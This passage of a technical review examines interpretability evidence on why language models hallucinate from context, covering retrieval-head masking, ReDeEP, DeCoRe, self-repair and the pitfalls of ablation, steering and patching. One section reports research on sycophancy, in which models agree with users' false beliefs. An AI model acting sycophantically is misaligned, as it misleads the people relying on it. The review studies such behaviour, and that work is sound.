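Zeroing a whole head can also harm a model in ways unrelated to copying, but a smaller edit gave similar results. Bayram zeroed 16 of the 128 dimensions in each of 30 retrieval heads, choosing dimensions that track long distances. OLMo-2's score fell to 0.885, while the same edit to other heads in the same layers left it at 1.00. The edit raised OLMo-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5, the score fell to 0.31 and perplexity rose by 10%, so that model seems to use these dimensions for more than retrieval.

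The list of retrieval heads also depends on the detector. Bayram used a quicker version of the retrieval score, and a stricter version selected a set of heads in Qwen2.5 that overlapped with the first by only 14%. Editing half of either set in this gentler way lowered the score by more than 0.9, so neither set is uniquely responsible for retrieval.

In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) masked the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model on more realistic tasks. One task, NQ-Swap, replaces the true answer in each document with another name and counts an answer as correct if it follows the document. MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. All scores are out of 100.

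| Task | Unedited | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 |
| Questions with a supporting document | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Trivia without a document | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |

Masking the retrieval heads did the most harm when the model had to take its answer from a document, and very little when it answered from memory. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The heads also support much more than copying facts. Wu and colleagues found that masking them harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep referring back to the question. *From Interpretability to Performance*, a 2026 study of retrieval heads, describes similar failures, in which models without these heads lost track of names, formatting instructions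 and their own chains of reasoning.

### Why masking does not explain ordinary errors

The unedited Llama-3-8B answered 39% of the NQ-Swap questions wrong. Masking ten retrieval heads raised this to 57%. The masking caused the extra 18 points, but this is little evidence of what caused the original 39% of errors, which occurred when no heads were masked.

In Che and Li's terms, masking these heads is a removal test of faithful copying, and its large effect shows that models use the heads to copy. Contextual hallucination is a different behaviour. Showing that it happens because the heads were inactive would also require evidence that they are less active on natural errors than on similar correct answers, and that restoring their normal outputs corrects those errors.

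Wu and colleagues report some evidence of the first kind. In their tests, retrieval heads were always active when an unmasked model found the needle, and partly or completely inactive when it hallucinated. This result is partly true by definition, because a head scores only when the model writes a token from the needle. If the model writes "beach", which isn't in the needle, every head scores zero for that token regardless of where it attends.

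When models with no heads masked invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which usually carries little useful information. When models copied the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to that passage, so inactivity can't explain those errors. Even for invented answers, it is unclear whether the inactivity came before the error. Once a model has begun writing an invented answer, its retrieval heads may be inactive because the correct passage contains nothing that continues the sentence. Wu and colleagues did not restore the heads' outputs to see whether the answers improved.

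A head's average score on needle-in-a-haystack tests is also a poor guide to what happened in a particular error. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads doing the retrieval change from one token to the next, and that ablating those active at a given step severely impairs the model. To study a particular error, a researcher would have to measure the heads at the token where it begins.

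### ReDeEP and errors with accurate documents

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied natural errors in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They considered only cases where the documents were accurate and relevant. They proposed that models hallucinate in these cases because MLP blocks in later layers add too much stored knowledge and copying heads contribute too little from the document.

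Copying heads do much the same job as retrieval heads, but researchers identify them from their weights instead of their behaviour. A copying head tends to raise the logit of whichever token it attends to.

ReDeEP computes two scores for each token the model writes. The context score starts with the tenth of the document's tokens to which a head attends most. It averages their final-layer states into a vector e and compares this with the final-layer state x of the new token:

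context score = cosine(e, x)

The knowledge score measures how much an MLP block changes the model's prediction. It converts the residual stream into token probabilities just before and just after the block, then calculates the distance between the two distributions with a standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The detector combines the two:

hallucination score = α × (knowledge scores of selected MLP blocks) − β × (context scores of selected copying heads)

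On RAGTruth, a set of document-based answers with human labels, the better of ReDeEP's two versions had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.82 in three Llama models, 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the best other method. Most of this performance came from the context score. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.723 with the context score alone and 0.733 with the knowledge score added.

A head's context score may measure the answer more than the head's contribution to it, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the head failed. Every head's score uses the same final state of the new token, so a word unrelated to the document will lower the score of almost every head. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones.

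To test causation, Sun and colleagues edited the model as it processed truthful answers. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five MLP blocks by ten. Both edits changed the model's loss significantly more than the same edits to nearby heads or blocks. The matched controls are a strength, but the experiment has the same limitation as masking, because it disrupts correct answers instead of repairing wrong ones. The tenfold increase is also weak evidence of how the MLP blocks' normal outputs affect the model.

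Sun and colleagues examined hallucinations that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced without any edit. For each false statement, they found the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote it, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage could reveal the conflict between the statement and the document. GPT-4o judged that it could in 77.5% of cases. If this is right, the heads had usually attended to the relevant passage and the model went wrong later. But there is no matching figure for truthful answers, so we can't tell whether attention was worse than usual on the errors. A head can also attend to the right passage and copy the wrong information from it.

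Other recent work also suggests that models often encode the right information from a text but don't use it in their answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested models on synthetic tasks in which they had to recall a value from a long text. When a model chose the wrong value, a probe on the final layer could still recover the right one far more often than chance, in one case 74% of the time. Repeating the right value near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. *FACTUM*, which analyses citations that fail to support a model's claims, also challenges the view that such errors result simply from over-reliance on stored knowledge.

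Sun and colleagues also used their detector to trigger a correction called AARF. Whenever a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the copying heads' outputs by 5 and the selected MLP blocks' outputs by 0.2 (or by 2 and 0.5 on a second dataset). In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o judged the edited answers somewhat more truthful overall.

Of these experiments, the AARF test comes closest to restoring the heads, because it acts on errors the model would otherwise make. But AARF amplifies the heads instead of returning them to a normal value, and it also changes the MLP blocks, so we can't tell which edit helped. Sun and colleagues did not report applying AARF to random heads for comparison. The instructions to GPT-4o also labelled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline", which could have influenced its choices.

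### DeCoRe and the contrast with a masked copy

Gema and colleagues turned masking into a way to reduce errors. At each step, their method, DeCoRe, runs the model once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. It then favours tokens that are more probable in the normal run:

p(token) ∝ p_normal^(1+α) / p_masked^α

In the main version, α is the entropy of the normal run's probabilities, so the correction is stronger when the model is less certain.

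Suppose that, given the document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the normal model gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "Mars" 40% and one other token 10%, which makes α about 0.94. The masked copy is less able to use the document, and gives "Paris" 80%, "Mars" 10% and the other token 10%. DeCoRe then lowers "Paris" to 17% and raises "Mars" to 78%, so the model follows the document.

The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the masked copy lacked either ten retrieval heads or ten random ones.

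| Task | Unedited | DeCoRe with retrieval heads | DeCoRe with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| Questions with a supporting document | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | 47.6 | 57.5 | 51.4 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Trivia without a document | 56.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 |

On NQ-Swap, the gain depended on choosing retrieval heads to remove from the copy. On MemoTrap, removing this many random heads worked just as well, though retrieval heads did better when 90 were removed (74.1 against 66.9). The main results use the best number of heads for each task, which probably makes them somewhat optimistic. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, DeCoRe raised the NQ-Swap score from 76.1 to 79.8.

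It would be natural to conclude that DeCoRe corrects errors that inactive retrieval heads had caused, but the formula suggests otherwise. If the heads contributed nothing at some step, masking them would change nothing. The two sets of probabilities would be the same, and the formula would return the model's original prediction. DeCoRe can promote "Mars" only because the heads had already raised its probability from 10% to 40%. Most of its corrections are therefore probably cases in which the heads were active but other components outweighed them. (A head that attends to the first token can still add something to the stream, so this argument is only approximate.)

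Contrasting the model with its masked copy can help even when the copy is no worse than the original. On MemoTrap, masking ten retrieval heads slightly raised the score, and contrasting the model with that copy raised it too. The correction also doesn't depend on finding the right heads. Context-aware decoding, an older method, contrasts the model's predictions with and without the document. It outperformed DeCoRe on NQ-Swap, scoring 74.2 with the smaller model and 84.7 with the larger one.

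### Heads that drive an error and heads that resist it

Explaining a natural error requires finding the components that push the model towards it, as well as those that push against it. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two in models that answer questions about images. The errors came from questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture. The same method could be applied to answers drawn from documents, though the results may not hold there.

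They first ran a model on the misleading question and measured how strongly it favoured the false answer:

L = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

They then patched one head's output from a neutral version of the question into the misleading run and measured L again. The head's score is the old L minus the new one.

Suppose the false answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and the true one with 0.2, so L is log 3, or about 1.10. If patching head A makes both probabilities 0.4, L falls to zero and the head's score is +1.10, which means head A was making the error more likely. If patching head B changes the probabilities to 0.72 and 0.12, L rises to about 1.79 and the head's score is −0.69, so head B was making the error less likely.

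Jiang and colleagues chose the heads using 256 examples and tested them on 500 others. They counted hallucinations after ablating the driving heads, the resisting heads, both groups together, and random sets of the same size, which shows the direction of each group's effect as well as its size. As expected, ablating driving heads reduced hallucinations, ablating resisting heads increased them, and ablating random heads had little effect.

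By this classification, retrieval heads look like resisting heads, because models hallucinate more when they are masked. A model could make a contextual error because its retrieval heads were weaker than usual, or because other components favoured the wrong answer more strongly than usual while the retrieval heads worked normally. Masking can't distinguish these explanations, since it would increase errors in both cases.

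A patching experiment could help show whether contextual hallucinations come from weak retrieval or from a failure to use what was retrieved. The researcher would collect contextual hallucinations from an unedited model, then find a version of each prompt that the model answers correctly, for example by repeating the key passage near the question. They would then copy the retrieval heads' outputs from the correct run into the failed one, just before the error begins. If this corrected many more answers than copying the outputs of random heads, weak retrieval would be a cause of those errors. If it corrected few, but patching later MLP blocks corrected many, the model had probably retrieved the right information but failed to use it.

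## Self-repair: why ablation can hide a cause

Masking retrieval heads had large effects, but ablating other features linked to hallucination has often had little or no effect. The model may still use those features, because later components can respond to an ablation in ways that restore part of what it removed. Researchers call this self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. It used 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

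They measured each layer's importance to the model's top-ranked token in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. They took replacement outputs from 15 other prompts and averaged the results because single replacements were noisy.

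For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

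The late MLP blocks also responded. In the unedited model, they often push down the logit of the leading token, but they pushed it down less when an ablation weakened that token. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation and nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

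Earlier researchers suggested that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

### Measuring the repair of one head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define

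self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit and an ablation removes all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.6. Then

self-repair = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

so the rest of the model has made up for 70% of the loss.

They ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of The Pile, the text used to train it. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. Models from other families showed the same pattern, especially in their later layers.

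Repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another. In the second case, removing the head made the correct token more likely. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between what they contributed and what the model lost without them. So we can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of the effect was repaired.

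### Repair by normalisation and by released suppression

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The cause is the final normalisation, through which entropy neurons also act. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

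Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 20, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.40 − 0.51 = −0.11 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor hides almost four-fifths of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for around 30% of self-repair, but they divide by the head's direct effect instead of by the total repair, and they cap each value between 0% and 100%. They describe the figure as directional. The share also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, normalisation's divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they set the output to zero. Many experimenters also use zeroing to silence heads and neurons linked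 to hallucination.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons do this on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

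### Backups, suppressors and redundancy

A small ablation effect can therefore have several explanations, with different implications for the ablated head. The invented examples below show three. The last column gives the change in the logit if the experimenter removes head A and freezes the later component at its output from the unedited run.

| Explanation | Before removing A | After removing A | Change in logit | Self-repair | Change with freezing |
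|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | A adds 2.0; a later head adds 0 | Later head adds 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| Released suppression | A adds 2.0; a later neuron subtracts 1.4 | Later neuron subtracts 0 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| Redundancy | A and B carry the same signal; a later neuron adds 2.0 if either is present | Later neuron adds 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a backup compensates for the loss of head A, the ablation understates what head A was supplying. If the ablation instead releases suppression, the small change accurately reflects head A's net contribution in the unedited model, which was only 0.6. Its direct effect of 2.0 overstates that contribution.

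Redundancy is different because head B carried the signal all along and no component compensates. The self-repair formula doesn't detect redundancy, since head A has no direct effect on the logit and removing it changes nothing.

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small. When the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads contribute much of the signal for "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit advantage of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight at their original outputs lowered the advantage by a further 0.57, so they had been compensating for the missing heads.

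Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components don't switch on after an ablation. They studied four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement towards their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. Most later components responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then respond sharply. Straight lines fitted at three steps also predicted the response at two others fairly well.

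Ahmad and colleagues found that 52 of 81 later components worked against the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. These proportions may not be typical, because the team chose components whose output vectors favour or oppose words related to truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the apparent repair they checked, probably because swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

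The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The contribution of the eight heads in GPT-2 grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, which is compatible with a proportional response. But the eight heads were already helping the right answer before the ablation, so released suppression can't be the whole explanation.

### Self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair across six Pythia models on the same kind of name task. They ablated retrieval heads until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the right name. They then repeated the ablation while freezing the later heads that had responded most, along with the heads that normally suppress the answer. The table gives the results in logits for four of the models.

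| Model | Contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with later heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired all of the damage and ended up slightly better than before, while the largest repaired only about a third. One reason is that the suppressing heads in the smallest model normally reduce the right name's advantage much more, so more of that advantage can return when they suppress it less.

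This suggests that self-repair may be a smaller problem for ablations in larger models, but the evidence comes from one simple task and models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, self-repair undid about 70% of the damage to factual recall, although those ablations removed whole attention layers.

The closest evidence at 70 billion parameters concerns sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found attention heads that respond to false statements both when a model judges them and when a user asserts them. Zeroing 13 of these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements.

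In larger models, Pandey tested such heads by copying the heads' outputs from prompts where the user was right into prompts where the user was wrong and, separately, by replacing the outputs with averages. A positive percentage means the effect was in the direction we would expect if the heads matter.

| Model | Copied, selected heads | Copied, random heads | Ablated, selected heads | Ablated, random heads |
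|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

Copying had an effect in all three models, but ablation had the expected effect only in Mistral. Pandey attributes ablation's failure in the 70-billion-parameter models to redundancy. That is plausible for Llama-3.1, where Pandey ablated only 57 of 5,120 heads, and it is compatible with the Pythia results because a model can spread a signal over more heads while repairing less damage. But Pandey didn't ablate more heads to test this explanation. Redundancy would also produce an effect near zero, so it doesn't explain the −20.1% in Llama-3.3.

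The same ablation had little effect on how often Llama-3.3 agreed with users. Pandey attributes this to a low starting rate of 3.5%, but that explanation is weak because another edit raised the rate by 27 points. In Llama-3.1, agreement changed by 3.5 points, with an interval from −10 to +17, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

### Null results for hallucination features

Self-repair matters especially when researchers count answers instead of measuring logits. Suppose a model wrongly says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, with "Sydney" leading "Canberra" by 1.0 logit, and a head that responds to familiar names adds 2.0 to "Sydney". Without repair, removing the head would correct the answer. But if a backup component restores 1.4, "Sydney" still leads by 0.4 and the model gives the same answer. An experiment on 500 similar questions could find no corrections,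 even though the head's signal had put the false answer ahead every time.

The null results for hallucination-associated neurons could have a similar explanation. Most of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had close correlates outside the set, and silencing the selected neurons would leave those correlates active. This is a good reason to silence whole groups of correlated neurons, but it isn't evidence that the groups cause errors. The weak effect of removing the known–unknown direction in Llama is also inconclusive.

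We also shouldn't assume that self-repair hides a cause whenever an ablation fails. The main self-repair experiments measured logits rather than counting hallucinations, mostly on simple tasks that the model could do correctly. We don't know how much models repair a signal that pushes them towards a false answer.

### Tests for a hidden cause

One way to look for a hidden cause is to ablate several components together. To choose them, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 Small, their ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model. Across a broader set of 12 tests,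 the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12), so it is better for finding possible backups than for proving their role.

Ablating a set of components can also produce a misleading null result if its members have opposite effects. When Jiang and colleagues removed both the attention heads that promote hallucinations about images and the heads that suppress them, the hallucination rate was often close to that of the unedited model. Researchers should therefore ablate each group separately as well as together.

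Freezing later components at their original outputs can show whether they compensated for an ablation. If removing a feature changes many answers only when later components are frozen, those components were compensating for its removal. But freezing can do damage of its own. In Pythia-2.8B, it raised the loss to twice the contribution that the ablation had removed. Freezing components that hadn't responded to the ablation is a useful control, and freezing only the normalisation divisor is a less disruptive first step.

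Measuring direct effects avoids the problem of later compensation, but it can miss the influence of many hallucination features because a component can affect the output directly only at the token where the model makes its prediction. A familiarity signal at the name of a film has to pass through attention heads to reach the answer, so its direct effect is zero even if the model depends on it. Path patching can help with such features because it changes what a component sends along one route and leaves the other routes unchanged.

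Che and Li's rescue test can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss, provided that the earlier edit also removes the feature's duplicates. In any test, the behavioural measure must be able to rise or fall. Huang, who compared faulty and correct head ablations, warns that accuracy can't show further damage once it reaches its floor and is a coarse measure near its ceiling. For example, Qwen3-8B already agreed with every false belief in Pandey's test, so no ablation could have raised its rate of agreement.

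## How an edit can make a mere correlate look like a cause

Self-repair can hide a real cause, but an edit can also make a mere correlate look like a cause, because every edit puts something into the model as well as taking something out. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the model was using, from spoofing, which inserts a value that later layers use as information. That value may be wrong or may conflict with the rest of the model's state. If spoofing changes the answer, a feature that only accompanies errors can appear to cause them.

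### What an ablation puts in a component's place

Methods of ablation differ in the value they insert.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | Foreign state it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every input | A stream without a constant that later layers rely on |
| Mean | The component's average output | Only the variation between inputs | An in-between value that no single input produces |
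| Resample | Its output on another, random input | Information about the current input | Signals about two different inputs in one stream |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a closely matched prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | A smaller conflict of the same kind |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's output least | Only the variation between inputs | A constant that may still be unusual |

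Zeroing is the riskiest choice when a component's average output is far from zero. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them wrong. One attention head writes 10.5 to one position in the residual stream when the answer will be wrong and 9.5 when it will be right, so its output detects errors perfectly. A later neuron is active whenever this number is above 5, and it adds 3 logits to whichever name the model has recalled, right or wrong. This puts the name 2 logits ahead of "I'm not sure".

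| Edit to the head | Number in the stream | Name's lead over "I'm not sure" | Wrong names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 or 10.5 | +2 | 50 | 50 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 10 | +2 | 50 | 50 |
| Resample | 9.5 or 10.5 | +2 | 50 | 50 |

The difference between 9.5 and 10.5 makes the head a good detector but has no effect on any answer. Zeroing the head also removes the constant part of its output, and without that part the model can't recall any names. An experimenter who zeroed the head and counted only false answers would mistakenly conclude that it causes hallucination.

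Li and Janson measured how much the replacement matters in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Gong and colleagues used. For each attention head and MLP block, they used training to search for the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the model's ordinary output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from another input-independent replacement must come from spoofing.

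For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the inserted value. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation even though it inserts values the component really produces, probably because a value from another sentence conflicts with the rest of the stream.

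These figures come from one task in a small model, but *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing too aggressive. In its experiments, which cut models down to the components a task needs, more components had to be kept when the rest were replaced with zeros.

Optimal ablation would be a demanding test for a supposed cause of hallucination. It replaces the feature's value with the constant that best preserves the model's ordinary answers, including the false ones, so if the false answers still disappear, the choice of constant is unlikely to be the reason. The questions used to find the constant must also include some that the model answers correctly or declines. A constant fitted only to false answers could preserve the signal that produces them, and a real cause would then seem to have no effect. Mean ablation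 has the same weakness if the average comes only from false answers.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, a steered residual stream almost never matches a state the model could reach by reading text. Only a finite number of prompts fit in a model's context window, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steered state lands exactly on one of these points with probability zero, whether the steering vector is random or a difference of means. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

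The theorem applies equally to tiny and enormous edits, so it is less damaging to steering than it sounds. It rules out exact matches between steered and natural states but doesn't settle whether a steered state can come close to a natural one.

In three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, Mishra and colleagues also measured how far the steered state at each position was from the states that every token in the vocabulary would produce there. Unedited states matched those of the prompt's own tokens almost exactly, while steered states were far from every candidate. Even at high steering strengths, the nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt. Steering therefore moved the state away from its own prompt without bringing it close to another prompt of the same length.

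An unusual state is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how it can mislead, using a network with four inputs and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this vector to the B states.

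| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through u₃, which is inactive on all four natural states, so we learn nothing from it about how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues draw this conclusion about the edit in general, although the second success works through u₁, which the network also uses for class A. The example is worrying because the edit is an ordinary difference of means at a strength of 1, rather than an oversized one.

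Keeping a feature within its natural range, as Che and Li did for the entity latents, makes such accidents less likely but can't prevent them all. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each number is within its natural range.

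### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

A patch along a single direction can produce the same kind of accident while looking much more precise. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, while h₂ could change the output but is always zero. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂:

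1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ along the chosen direction, but only because h₁ differs.
2. The patch writes this difference along the whole direction, which adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂.
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5, exactly as if the experimenter had copied h₃.

The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input, yet it never touched h₃.

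Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small by training directions so that patching along them would make the model score the wrong name above the right one in sentences about two people. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weight matrix ignores. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits.

| Site | Whole site patched | Trained direction | Direction without the ignored part |
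|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, the direction lost most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly favored the correct name. It is a warning sign when a direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it. In the residual stream, the trained direction kept nearly all of its effect.

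In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the same test would reject h₃, the direction the small network really uses. When they removed the ignored part of h₃, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction, so we can't settle the dispute with the small network.

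Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so one that removes about half of the preferred name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by planting extra pathways in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. An edit that succeeded with the pathways on and failed with them off had worked through the wrong mechanism.

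Checking whether an edited state lies close to natural ones did not catch the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual range, distance to the nearest natural state identified these edits with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.44. They tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. The problem was worse when Liu and Chen trained directions on the same task with such pathways present, as 81% to 100% of the successes then relied mainly on the planted pathways. A direction that a researcher has optimised to change hallucinations therefore needs more scrutiny than a simple difference of means.

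### Damage that looks like a correction

An edit can change the rate of false answers without acting on a mechanism specific to hallucination. An edit that damages recall may make the model give more wrong names, while one that makes every name less likely may make it hedge and so give fewer false answers. Methods that contrast a model with a weakened copy face a related problem, because the copy may have lost ordinary language ability along with the unwanted behaviour, as Huang notes in the review of interventions.

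The choice of measure can make such damage look like a correction. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between two logits, but they warn that it can improve when an edit breaks the model. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 90% and "Canberra" 2%. An edit then spreads the probability over thousands of tokens, leaving "Sydney" with 3% and "Canberra" with 1%. The logit difference moves from −3.8 to −1.1, which looks like a large shift towards the right answer, even though "Canberra" has become less likely.

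Probability and accuracy can also mislead. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so the last of several contributors can appear to cause the whole change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and checking the individual logits when the measures disagree.

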